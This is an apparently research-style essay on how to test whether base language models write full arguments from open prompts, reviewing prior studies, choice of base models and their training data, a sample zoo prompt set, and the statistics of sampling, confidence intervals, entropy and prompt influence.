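*An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs* (de Wynter, Wang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to counting good and bad reasoning in completions, though it is already old. The researchers gave nine models the same 75 prompts, fifteen from each of five groups. Some prompts were very short and open, such as "Growing up in Leeuwarden" and "Large language models are". Others were famous opening lines, passages cut from the middle of speeches and articles, or factual questions. The researchers ran each model five times on each prompt and kept the longest text after removing repetition. Human annotators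 then marked the texts for several faults, including logical fallacies (such as faulty proofs and self-contradiction) and discourse flaws (such as bad grammar, bad formatting and poor argumentation).

The nine models were a mixture of base and post-trained ones. These six show the range:

| Model | Training | Texts with logical fallacies | Texts with discourse flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Base | 45.3% | 73.3% |
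| OPT | Base | 40.0% | 78.7% |
| LLaMA | Base | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| OPT-IML | OPT trained to follow instructions | 54.7% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4 | Post-trained | 17.3% | 36.0% |
| ChatGPT | Post-trained | 7.6% | 24.2% |

Post-training didn't have a uniform effect. OPT-IML had fewer discourse flaws than OPT, its base model, but more of its texts contained fallacies (41 of 75, compared with 30). LLaMA, a base model, had the same rate of fallacies as GPT-4. All of these models are far behind current ones, so the percentages are only of historical interest.

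Even when they were new, these results could not have shown how base models extend short prompts into full arguments. A text with no fallacies may also have no arguments, so a list of a zoo's opening hours would get a perfect score. The annotators also did not count fluent nonsense as a discourse flaw, so they might have found few flaws in the disconnected zoo essay in the previous section. And because the researchers always kept the longest of five outputs, a model that usually stopped after one sentence would have appeared to write longer texts than it typically did.

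De Wynter and colleagues noticed that OPT tended to write dialogues, such as Reddit threads. A thread can contain a claim, an objection and a reply from different invented commenters without reaching an overall conclusion, so someone coding arguments could easily mistake it for a full argument.

In an informal experiment, the experimenter gave the base version of DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model from 2025, a one-sentence introduction to a conversation between a human and an AI assistant. The assistant was called Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5, none of which existed when the model's training data ended in July 2024. The experimenter sampled 50 completions for each name at temperature 1, with a limit of 2,000 tokens. The prompt set the genre and named a speaker, but it didn't raise a question for debate or favour any view.

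Many of the 150 completions were incoherent. Some turned into stories about AI or excerpts from papers about it, and the experimenter set these aside to focus on the conversations. The coherent conversations fell into nine loose groups, including simple questions and answers, role play, emotional support, writing exercises, vague scientific speculation that the assistant politely praised, and exchanges in which the "human" was obviously another chatbot.

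The model usually began by adding to the prompt. For example, it extended "Claude-5" to "Claude-5.3", or wrote a description of the assistant that sometimes sounded like a press release. These additions could determine the rest of the completion. In one completion, the description calls Grok-5 an artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) whose purpose is to serve all of humanity. The human asks what principles such a system should follow. The assistant lists some, explains how its own design follows them, and then discusses risks and remedies.

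The completion has some of the marks of a systematic position, which the prompt had not asked for. But the model also wrote the human's side of the conversation, inventing a person who wanted principles, so it was responding to a request much as if a tester had typed one. Completions like this fall between an unrequested argument and an ordinary answer to a question, and a tester should probably count them separately.

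The experiment also shows how misleading a single completion can be. In one of the conversations with GPT-5, the assistant says it has no feelings. In another, which the model set in Boston in 2017, the assistant says yes when asked whether it is conscious. Someone could have published either one alone as the base model's view of machine consciousness, but both more likely reflect the kind of scene the model had begun to write.

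The experimenter had Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarise each completion and label the simulated assistant as aligned (roughly, well-behaved), misaligned or unclear. Some labels were badly wrong. For example, the model labelled an endlessly comforting, always available therapist as aligned, though the experimenter considered this the most worrying pattern. The experimenter ended up ignoring the labels. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, chose completions for a person to read, but it worked only from the summaries, so it could miss anything they left out. The experimenter quoted the conversations that seemed most typical and shortened most of them.

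There are no figures for how common each group was, and nobody checked the completions for arguments. The full transcripts are public, so someone could still read and classify all 150. They would have to account for the training data, because DeepSeek's base model had evidently learned from text that chatbots wrote. In one completion, the assistant introduces itself as Claude, created by Anthropic to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", which is how the real Claude used to describe itself.

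### What recent studies count instead

A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that count full arguments in base-model completions. Several similar studies count topics, metaphors or features of style instead.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) used eight prompts that left the choice of topic to the model, sampled 50 completions of each at temperature 1 from a base model and from its post-trained counterpart, and recorded the topic of every completion. The post-trained model's topics were much more concentrated in every domain. Using the same design to record each completion's conclusion instead of its topic would give a distribution of conclusions for each prompt.

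The same study also started some responses for the models with words about a topic the model would not otherwise have written about. The post-trained model's next words became less predictable, as if its topic had already been set and the opening had disrupted it. The base model's next words became more predictable, and the researchers suggest this is because its topic had not been set, so a specific opening narrowed a wide range of possible texts. A sentence that favours one side of a dispute might narrow a base model's conclusions in the same way, though the study did not test this.

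Fortier and colleagues found a similar effect on a smaller scale with metaphors. Their prompt included three examples, and when they replaced these with examples about tides, storms and droughts, the base models' metaphors also shifted towards nature. The researchers concluded that base models learn several preferences, and that context can influence which of them appears.

Some completions do not address the prompt's request. Cheng and colleagues asked models for a creative solution to the problems of Clara, a student with a part-time job and a heavy course load. The base version of Qwen3-8B produced a line about how to entice donors. Llama 3.1 8B produced a question about how Clara could decide what to do, which restates the problem. Gemma 3 12B wrote that there would be partial credit for good ideas, as though finishing an exam paper. All three lines are plausible continuations of a text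 that looks like an exercise, but none is a solution. A prompt's formatting can have an even stronger effect. When a programming prompt ended with the marks that close a block of code, base models often wrote nothing, apparently because such marks tend to come at the end of a document.

The researchers chose these examples to illustrate a failure, so, like OpenAI's, they are not a random sample. They show that a base model may do almost nothing with a prompt that openly asks for ideas, but not how often this happens. The three models are also small. Post-trained models can fail too when a prompt gives them little to work with. Kwon and Zou found that their nearly empty prompts often led to endless repetition, and that Llama's repeated text included links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts.

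Large collections of unselected base-model text exist. *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, for example, includes continuations that davinci-002 and the base version of Llama 3.1 405B wrote for real texts. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* compares the style of output from these and other models, and notes that Llama produced no usable text in Czech. A coder could look for arguments in the English material. The prompts are not ideal, because the opening of a newspaper editorial already suggests that an argument should follow, and some openings also give away the conclusion. But many of the source texts are of other kinds, and an argument after the opening of a travel article or a short story would be interesting.

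### How the cases compare

| Case | Prompt | Model | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on recycling | Fixed | Base | One completion, labelled "25 tries" |
| *Guardian* essay | Fixed, with instructions | Base | Parts of eight essays, edited together |
| Answers in Dennett's manner | Open questions | GPT-3 with extra training on Dennett | Four per question, screened for length |
| Nine models compared in 2023 | Mixed | Base and post-trained | Longest of five |
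| DeepSeek conversations | Open | Base | Typical examples quoted, all transcripts public |

Most of the striking cases depend on a prompt that had already settled the conclusion, on someone's choice of outputs, or on extra training. Both famous essays involved a prompt of this kind and heavy selection of outputs. Only the essay on recycling can be read as the model wrote it, and it falls short of a full argument. The DeepSeek experiment avoids most of these problems because it used a plain base model and an open prompt, and its complete transcripts are available. However, its prompt invited a conversation, and its author was looking for something else.

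The evidence also comes from GPT-2 and the first GPT-3, which are six or seven years old. Current base models may write full arguments from open prompts quite often. Testing this would require generating a few hundred completions from one of them, keeping them all, and coding each one for whether it makes a full argument.

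## Choosing a base model and writing the prompts

The first step in that test is choosing a model, and the word "base" in a model's name doesn't reliably mean that it was trained only on ordinary text. According to *Trinity Large*, Arcee AI's account of how it trained a family of large models, most base releases have "some instruction data baked in". Instruction data are the requests and good answers that developers use in post-training. Completions from a model trained on them can't show what comes from predicting ordinary text alone.

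### What the word "base" can hide

Assistant-written text gets into pretraining data in several ways. Some gets in by accident, when people post chatbot output on the web. Developers also create synthetic data by having models rewrite web pages or produce exercises. Many developers add curated material, including instruction data, in a late phase of pretraining called midtraining.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists the full contents of one such phase. After the main part of pretraining, the base model trained on another 100 billion tokens. About 6% of these were instruction data, and about 8% were "thinking traces", in which a model works through a problem at length. Including the synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions, more than half of the mix was synthetic.

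The developers included instruction data and thinking traces because leaving them out of an earlier version of the mix lowered the model's average test score from 50.7 to 48.8, with worse results on every group of tests. The paper also cites evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, so a small amount of data added then could have a large effect.

A tester can't rule out instruction data in a base model's training by checking its output for chat formatting. The Olmo team tried keeping a chat template's special tokens in the instruction data, but the resulting model printed them so often that its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0. The team then replaced the template with blank lines between messages. The finished base model may therefore never print a chat marker, even though it was trained on about a billion tokens from the collection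 used to turn Llama into the assistant Tülu 3.

A model that continues plain text is not necessarily a base model. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* includes GPT-3.5 Turbo in a text-continuation mode, but warns that the model had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Model names can also mislead. OpenAI's davinci-002 is a base model, but text-davinci-002, which OpenAI retired in 2024, was an instruction-following model from its InstructGPT series.

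The tester therefore has to read the training documentation, which should give the date when the training data end, the contents of any midtraining, and whether the developer has released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before that phase. Behaviour can still expose a problem. If the model often answers a bare question with "Certainly!" and a bulleted list, it has evidently learned from assistant-written text, but the absence of such answers is very weak evidence that it hasn't.

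### Comparing the candidates

Of the well-known models, davinci-002 has probably seen the least assistant text. OpenAI's developer documentation page *davinci-002* gives its knowledge cutoff as September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The stylistic benchmark compares it to "pre-nuclear steel", which was made before atomic tests spread radioactive fallout. The model is probably no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave September 28, 2026 as its shutdown date, and by mid-November OpenAI no longer listed it among upcoming retirements. Existing collections of its output are still useful, but it was weak by current standards, so if it rarely argued, lack of ability could be the reason.

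Fully open models come with their training data as well as their parameters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, released with thousands of checkpoints saved during training. The specialised data, which include instructions, were added late in training, so a tester can pick a checkpoint from before then. The earlier web text may still contain stray chatbot output, but anyone can look for it, and *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that matches a model's output against the whole training set. Researchers can also study the political content of the data.

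Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, is also fully open, and its training text predates ChatGPT. But its largest model has only 12 billion parameters and was trained on far less text than recent models. Pythia is a good choice for studying how training produces a behaviour, provided that its models show that behaviour.

The large open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are more capable, but their developers usually disclose less about the data. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human style in the English part of the stylistic benchmark. Its completions differed from the human continuations about as much as the two halves of a human text differ. This is encouraging, since nobody can rule out that the model trained on other models' output. But the researchers gave it 500 words of human prose to imitate, and the habits of assistants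 might show more with a prompt of two sentences.

Arcee AI released a checkpoint called TrueBase for researchers who want to avoid instruction data. It has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. The company trained it on 10 trillion tokens, none of them instruction data, and saved it before annealing, the final stretch of training in which developers reduce the size of the parameter updates. Arcee AI also offers the finished base model and a lightly post-trained version from the same run, so a tester can give all three the same prompts. The company's smaller *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal* also comes from before annealing and is cheaper to run.

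TrueBase's training data still included machine-written text, though. The full training mix had 17 trillion tokens, and the company reports generating more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data for it. The phases after TrueBase covered only 7 trillion tokens, so if all the synthetic data went into the mix, TrueBase must have trained on at least a trillion tokens of it. Much of the synthetic data was existing text that a model had rephrased. This may be less of a problem than assistant conversations, but it could still affect how TrueBase builds a paragraph.

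No candidate is at once large, clean and fully documented. TrueBase seems the best choice for the main test, with an OLMo 2 checkpoint as a second model because its data can be inspected. Comparing OLMo 2 checkpoints from before and after training on the late data would also be useful. If full arguments were much more common in the later checkpoint, the late data would be the most likely cause.

### What one friendly sentence can do

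The choice of prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In August 2026, Fortier and colleagues published an unusually clear demonstration of this with three base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. The models completed metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For each topic and style of prompt, the researchers took 100 samples of at most 30 tokens. They used three styles:

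- The plain prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", with the topic changed as needed.
- The prompt with examples listed three familiar metaphors (life as a journey, love as a battlefield, anger as a fire) before the unfinished one.
- The assistant prompt was the plain prompt with "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it.

The plain prompt gave varied answers. Llama compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm, and one completion described nostalgia as the smell of vanilla in a grandmother's kitchen. With the assistant prompt, 87% of its metaphors for time compared it to a river. The table gives the most common image for each topic under that prompt.

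| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

The river is the most extreme result in the table, and most of the other figures are far lower. The contrast with the plain prompt is also hard to measure exactly, because a program extracted each image by looking for phrases of the form "time is a river", and plain completions often took other forms. Even so, the sample texts in the paper look much more varied under the plain prompt.

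Like an assistant's voice, the list of familiar metaphors made the answers alike by prompting the model to write about rivers and thieves. In a follow-up limited to metaphors for time, another set of well-known examples produced rivers in 82% of completions and thieves in 17%. Less conventional examples cut these shares to 27% and 2%, and the remaining completions used 26 different images. Clichés in a prompt seem to make a base model more likely to continue with clichés.

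The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand instructions and answers, 30 of them metaphors about other topics. The trained model had clear favourite images for most topics. Adding a single example of a favourite image usually made the model use it more often. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model began using that comparison only after five to seven copies were added.

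If arguments work the same way, a little instruction data would mostly make a model's most common conclusions more common. That would only slightly reassure a tester who has to use a contaminated model, because training sometimes changed which answer was most common. Llama's most common image for nostalgia, for example, was a time machine in the base model and a photograph after further training.

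Fortier and colleagues conclude that the sameness probably begins in pretraining. Their evidence supports this if pretraining includes everything before formal post-training. It is weaker support for the claim that ordinary human text is enough to cause the sameness, since Olmo 3 had already seen instruction data and the other two models may have too. Repeating the experiment on TrueBase would help settle this.

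The study looked at metaphors, where the model's main choice takes a word or two, while an argument requires many choices that have to fit together. A friendly opening might make a model's conclusions more uniform, or it might make the model present both sides without reaching a conclusion. The results are a good reason for testers to keep such phrases out of their prompts, but testers can't use them to predict how an argument would change.

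### What happens with almost no prompt

Kwon and Zou's February 2026 study used 36 openings that named no topic, six in each of six styles. The openings included conversational words, single punctuation marks, "Let's reason about this carefully.", "I want to talk about something.", "Shall we explore something?" and "The authors argue that". Each of the 16 models produced 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens.

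Some of the preferences were mild. Literature, Llama's most common subject, made up only 9.1% of its texts, just ahead of psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of its texts, compared with 2.6% for Qwen, 1.9% for Llama and almost none for GPT-OSS. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions.

All sixteen models were post-trained, so their habits can be compared with those of base models but don't show how base models behave. The study recorded what the texts were about but not whether they argued for anything, even when they followed the prompt "The authors argue that".

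Two of its findings are still useful for writing prompts. When the researchers split the openings into two halves with the same mix of styles, both halves led to nearly the same subjects. But openings that sounded like a research paper led to more medicine and biology, while conversational openings and punctuation marks led mostly to mathematics and programming. The kind of document an opening suggests may therefore affect the subject more than the opening's exact words do.

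The researchers also caution against treating what a model tends to write as a measure of what it can do. GPT-OSS rarely wrote about law without being asked, but it doesn't necessarily do worse than other models on legal tests. Similarly, a base model that seldom argues after an open-ended prompt may argue well when the prompt calls for an argument.

An informal experiment tried minimal prompts on a base model, a compressed version of Llama 3 8B. The experimenter ran each condition about 20 times, repeatedly feeding the model's output back to it as the next prompt. When the model started from an empty prompt or a single token, its output had no recognisable structure. After "You are a helpful assistant.", it repeated that sentence and then drifted into other declarations. After a greeting from an imaginary user, it wrote grammatical sentences that meant little, including one about a car stopping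 an automobile in a garage.

This evidence is weak because feeding the output back encourages repetition, messages from the software leaked into some of the baseline runs, and the test for whether a text showed roles or goals was a simple word search. Still, the experiment suggests that a prompt can be too short to test anything interesting. A prompt should contain enough text to establish a subject and sound like the beginning of a real document.

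### How to write the prompts

The tester needs a question that has two clear answers and divides informed people. An invented local dispute, such as one about a city zoo, works well because the model is less likely to have memorised a particular essay about it.

The open, leaning and fixed prompts should then differ as little as possible. They should all start with the same open question and differ only in the second sentence, which gives a neutral fact in the open prompt, a suggestive fact in the leaning prompt and a verdict in the fixed prompt. The three zoo prompts from the introduction show what the terms mean, but they would make a poor experiment. One mentions a council vote, another describes an elephant pacing on concrete, and the third gives a reason as well as a conclusion. If their completions differed, it would be unclear which of these differences was the cause.

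Every leaning prompt also needs a counterpart that leans the other way, ideally with only a few words changed. Suppose a prompt reporting the deaths of lynx cubs leads to essays in favour of closing the zoo. The deaths may have caused the model to argue for closure, or it may write such essays whatever happens to the cubs. A second prompt in which the cubs survive can distinguish between these explanations. Fixed prompts need counterparts as well, since a model may argue better for one side than the other.

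Writing several paraphrases of each prompt helps ensure that the results don't depend on one particular wording. The paraphrases should also vary the order of the options, because "keep the zoo or close it" ends on closing, and the model might argue for closing just because it was mentioned last.

The tester should vary genre cues separately, using a line that can be added to any prompt. The word "Opinion" at the top of a page makes an argument more likely, so an argument that follows it is not unprompted in the sense used here. It does show what the model can do when the genre calls for an argument. An encyclopedia entry is a harder test, because encyclopedias usually describe disputes without taking a side. A forum post falls between the two.

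The way a prompt ends can change how the model continues it. An example in QSTN's *Guide*, the documentation of a tool for running surveys with language models, gives the tiny base model Qwen3-0.6B-Base a question about how to spend a quiet afternoon, with four lettered options. The model continues with a remark about percentages when the prompt stops after the options, but chooses option A when the prompt ends with "Answer: (". Every prompt in an essay experiment should therefore end in the same way, preferably with a complete sentence and a full stop. No space should follow the full stop, because in most models a token includes the space before its word, and a trailing space can lead to odd continuations.

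### A complete prompt set

Every prompt in this example has the title "The future of the city zoo", followed by one of three opening sentences:

1. "The city council must decide whether to keep the zoo or close it."
2. "Whether the city zoo closes or stays open is now up to the council."
3. "The council has two proposals before it: one would keep the city zoo and the other would close it."

The second sentence comes from the table. Wording 1 goes with the first opening sentence, and so on.

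| Prompt | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The lynx enclosure is just inside the main gate. | Visitors pass the lynx enclosure on their way in. | The lynx enclosure is the first one after the ticket office. |
| Leaning towards closing | None of the lynx cubs born there last spring lived to see the summer. | Every lynx cub born there last spring was dead by June. | By summer the zoo had lost every lynx cub born there in the spring. |
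| Leaning towards keeping | All of the lynx cubs born there last spring lived to see the summer. | Every lynx cub born there last spring was thriving by June. | By summer the zoo had not lost a single lynx cub born there in the spring. |
| Fixed on closing | The zoo should close. | The right decision is to close it. | The better proposal is to close it. |
| Fixed on keeping | The zoo should stay open. | The right decision is to keep it. | The better proposal is to keep it. |

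This gives fifteen prompts. Each can appear with the title alone or with one of these genre lines above it:

- "Opinion"
- "City Encyclopedia, fourth edition"
- "Local forum: general discussion"

For example, the second wording of the prompt that leans towards closing looks like this as a forum post:

> Local forum: general discussion
>
> The future of the city zoo
>
> The council will now decide whether the city zoo closes or stays open. Every lynx cub born there last spring was dead by June.

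The encyclopedia line should appear only with the open and leaning prompts. A sentence such as "The zoo should close" doesn't belong in an encyclopedia, so the model might continue the text as something other than an encyclopedia article. Excluding the six combinations this rules out leaves 54 prompts.

Before sampling, the tester should show the fifteen prompts without genre lines to a few people who don't know the experiment's purpose, and ask which conclusion they expect. If most of them expect the same conclusion from a prompt meant to be open, it isn't open. The prompts that lean one way should also lean about as strongly as those that lean the other way. Dead cubs may well move readers more than healthy ones, in which case the tester could let one cub survive.

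Even 100 samples per prompt would give 5,400 completions to code, although the right number depends on how precise the comparison has to be. A tester with limited time could start with the three open prompts and no genre line, since these most directly test whether the model argues without being asked. The wording should be final before the main sampling begins, because rewriting a prompt until it produces an impressive essay is a way of selecting the result, just like publishing the best of 25 tries.

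## Sampling completions and measuring how much the prompt decides

Once the wording is final, the tester samples many completions of each prompt, because a single completion shows only what the model can write. If that completion is a full argument, the probability of getting one from that prompt could still be anything from 90% to one in a thousand.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that 10% of a prompt's completions are full arguments. The chance that a sample of $n$ completions includes at least one is

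$$1-(1-0.1)^n$$

If one completion in ten is a full argument, 20 completions have an 88% chance of including at least one. Someone who samples 20 and keeps the best will therefore usually have a full argument to show. OpenAI's essay on recycling was labeled "25 tries", and a model that argued well in only 3% of its samples would have a 53% chance of doing so at least once in that many tries.

Information theory can measure how much a person contributes by choosing among completions. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, so picking one completion from 20 adds at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, and less if the choice is predictable. *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (Gwern, 2025), an essay about AI-generated illustrations, counts human choices in the same way. Picking the best of four images adds at most 2 bits, and five to ten rounds of this add at most 20. Similarly,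 a writer who keeps the best of four generated versions of each paragraph can add up to 20 bits over ten paragraphs, as much as by choosing one finished essay from about a million.

The side an essay takes on a yes-or-no question is at most one bit of information, so a person who picks one completion from 20 can easily determine the conclusion, perhaps without meaning to.

Another form of selection is to keep sampling until an argument appears and then stop. If 10% of completions contain an argument, this takes ten tries on average. But if many testers did this and each estimated the share as one divided by their number of tries, their estimates would average 26%, because a few would succeed on the first or second try and report 100% or 50%. The tester should fix the number of completions in advance, keep them all, including the empty ones, and publish them with the settings that produced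 them.

### How many completions to sample

A share measured in a sample is only an estimate, so it needs a confidence interval. The 95% intervals calculated from repeated samples should contain the true share 95% of the time. The usual textbook formula assumes that estimates follow a bell curve, and it often fails with small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data with known true values. With 100 data points, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when the measured share is 0% or 100%. If none of 20 completions is an argument, it gives an interval of zero width, as if it were certain that the model never writes one.

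Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of completions and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table gives the results for three observed shares.

| Completions | 0% observed | 10% observed | 60% observed |
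|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0–16% | 3–30% | 39–78% |
| 100 | 0–4% | 6–17% | 50–69% |
| 400 | 0–1% | 7–13% | 55–65% |

Twenty completions can show that arguments occur but not whether they are rare or fairly common. A hundred per prompt is a reasonable start. Comparing two prompts takes more, because the share of completions that contain arguments is uncertain for both. If the shares are near one half, they have to differ by about 14 percentage points for the difference to be clear with 100 completions per prompt, and by about 7 points with 400.

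Pooling completions from different wordings of a prompt can make a result look more precise than it is. A hundred completions of each of three wordings make 300 texts but sample only three wordings. Bowyer and colleagues studied the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. With little data, the textbook confidence intervals contained the true value less often than stated, even after a standard correction for grouped questions. Reporting each wording separately is safer and also helps when checking later whether a stance stays the same after the prompt is reworded.

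### Temperature, length limits and loops

Decoding settings affect base models more than post-trained ones. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, gave Llama models 200 science and mathematics questions, with five worked examples in each prompt. They compared a less random setting (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9) with sampling from the models' full probability distribution (temperature 1.0, no top-p).

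| Model | Correct, cautious setting | Correct, full probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 63.0% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 78.5% | 75.9% |

According to the paper's summary, post-trained models typically vary by less than 10%. But the smaller one here lost almost a fifth of its score, so model size evidently matters as well as training.

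An argument, like a worked solution, can fail at any step, so sampling from the full probabilities may make a model look worse at arguing than it is. But a low temperature can make nearly all the completions agree when the model has only a modest preference. *From Simulation to Enaction* tracked how uncertain the base version of Llama 3.1 70B was about each next token as it continued web text. At temperature 1, the uncertainty stayed roughly level. At lower temperatures, it fell as the text went on, apparently because each unsurprising token made the next one easier to predict.

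A sensible compromise is to do the main run at temperature 1.0 with top-p at 0.9, do a smaller run at temperature 0.6, and report the two separately. If full arguments are common at 0.6 but rare at 1.0, the model can probably write them, but unlucky token draws often lead it off track.

The length limit should be high enough for most completions to finish. Yang and colleagues raised the limit on one task from 60 tokens to 512 for this reason, and allowed 1,024 for stories. An essay may need 2,000. The tester should report how many completions still hit the limit. If 30 of 100 completions are cut off before they become full arguments, and 12 of the other 70 are full arguments, the share with no limit could have been anything from 12% to 42%.

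Base models can also continue past the end of a document, for example by adding readers' comments after an opinion piece or starting another article. Coders should stop at the first clear ending. Otherwise, they could credit the essay with answering an objection that only an invented commenter answered.

Some completions will get stuck in a loop, and these should stay in the sample too. If 20 of 100 completions loop and 12 of the others are full arguments, the share of full arguments is 12%, and discarding the loops would raise it to 15%. If loops are so common that the results are useless, the tester can change the settings and restart the run, but should also report the failed run.

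### The conclusion distribution

Suppose 100 completions of the open prompt about the zoo include 60 that favour closing it, 25 that favour keeping it and 15 that reach no conclusion. The entropy of this distribution measures how spread out it is:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c = 0.6(0.74)+0.25(2)+0.15(2.74)\approx 1.35\text{ bits}$$

Raising 2 to this power gives the effective number of conclusions, about 2.6, which means the conclusions are as varied as if there were 2.6 equally common ones. If all 100 completions agreed, the effective number would be 1, and an even three-way split would give 3.

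"No conclusion" counts as an outcome here, which may be misleading. Among the 85 completions that reach a conclusion, the split is 71% to 29%, the entropy is 0.87 bits and the effective number is 1.8. A report should give the figures both with and without the inconclusive completions. It should also give the shares, because swapping those for closing and keeping would not change the entropy.

The 95% Wilson intervals are 50% to 69% for closing, 18% to 34% for keeping and 9% to 23% for no conclusion. Closing is clearly more common than keeping, but the sample only barely shows that most completions favour closing. The effective number of conclusions has a rough interval of 2.3 to 2.8.

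The tester should also count the full arguments in each group, since some texts contain a verdict but no reasons. If 20 of the 60 texts for closing contain a full argument and only 2 of the 25 for keeping do, the model may be better at arguing for closing.

### How widely base models branch

Yang and colleagues apply a similar calculation to tokens. Their branching factor is the effective number of plausible next tokens, averaged over a text:

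$$B(x)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right)$$

$H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)$ is the entropy of the $N$-token texts that the model might write after prompt $x$, this time in natural logarithms. A model that always chose between two equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 2.

The researchers sampled 50 outputs per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. The tasks included writing news and stories and answering exam questions. Overall, base models had branching factors two to five times as high as their post-trained versions. The gap was widest at the start of the output, where the branching factor could be 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the post-trained one. If those values held for the first five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 effective openings ($12^5$) and the post-trained model between two and three.

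The gap depends heavily on the settings. At temperature 0.6, the two 70B models had almost identical branching factors on the science and mathematics questions, at 1.31 and 1.28. A tester who used only a low temperature could miss most of what distinguishes a base model.

Branching usually narrowed as the text went on, in both base and post-trained models, even when the prompt was a string of random tokens. To find out why, the researchers replaced the beginning of a model's output with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again, so the narrowing seems to come from the model conditioning on its own growing text. *From Simulation to Enaction* found no such narrowing at temperature 1. The difference may be due to top-p sampling, which works a little like a lower temperature.

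This narrowing is a reason to start every completion from the original prompt. If a tester writes one good opening paragraph with the model and then samples 100 endings, the texts will agree with each other far more than 100 completions sampled independently from the prompt.

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers a model towards narrow paths that already exist in the base model. When the base version of Llama 3 70B gave no next word a high probability, they had a small post-trained model supply the word, and the branching factor dropped quickly. (An assistant's phrase at the start of a prompt has a comparable effect on metaphors.) In one series of models that wrote stories, training on examples of instructions and answers lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and training on preferences then lowered it only to 2.17.

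A high branching factor does not imply varied conclusions, since a model can have many ways to say that the zoo should close. Conversely, if one early token decides between closing the zoo and keeping it open, and everything after it is predictable, the branching factor will be close to 1 even though the conclusions split evenly. Fifty samples miss some rare continuations, so the figures are better read as lower bounds. Comparisons between model families mean little because models divide text into tokens differently.

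### Measuring the prompt's influence

A tester who can read a model's probabilities can also ask how much a prompt contributed to one particular completion. The measure proposed here compares the completion's log-probability after the prompt with its log-probability after a neutral opening, $x_0$, such as "This is the beginning of an article.":

$$I(y;x)=\log_2 P(y\mid x)-\log_2 P(y\mid x_0)$$

For this calculation, the tester gives the model the finished completion $y$ twice, once after each opening, and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens each time, without generating any new text. These should be the model's full probabilities, because under top-p sampling a single token outside the permitted set would give the whole completion a probability of zero.

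Suppose an essay arguing for closing the zoo has a log-probability of −830 bits after the prompt that leans towards closing, and −890 bits after the neutral opening. The prompt's influence is 60 bits, so it made this text about a billion billion times more likely. Nearly all of that increase may come from the prompt's subject rather than its lean towards closing, because nothing in the neutral opening makes zoos, councils or lynx likely to come up.

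Comparing against the open prompt about the zoo removes most of this effect. If the essay scores −834 bits after the open prompt, the leaning prompt's influence falls to 4 bits. Even those 4 bits could reflect a mention of dead lynx cubs and have little to do with the verdict. A high value shows that the prompt made the text more likely, but not that it settled the conclusion, that the model copied anything or that the argument is poor.

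To measure influence on the conclusion itself, the tester can compare shares:

$$I(c;x)=\log_2\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(c\mid x_0)}$$

Suppose 60% of completions favor closing when the prompt is open, 80% when it leans towards closing, and 30% when it leans against closing. The prompt that leans towards closing then has an influence of 0.4 bits on that conclusion, and the one that leans against it has an influence of −1 bit. Both are much smaller than the 60 bits for the whole text, but they measure how much the prompt affects the conclusion.

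The average of the whole-text measure over many completions sampled from the prompt can't be negative, except by chance, so a positive average is expected. The measure also reflects the prompt's effect mainly on the early tokens. Once the completion has mentioned lynx, the word is in the text after either opening, so the next mention adds little. If the prompt causes the model to write "The zoo should close" in its first sentence, and 300 words of reasons follow from that sentence, the reasons will add little to the measure. Low values late in a text therefore don't show that the prompt has stopped influencing the completion.

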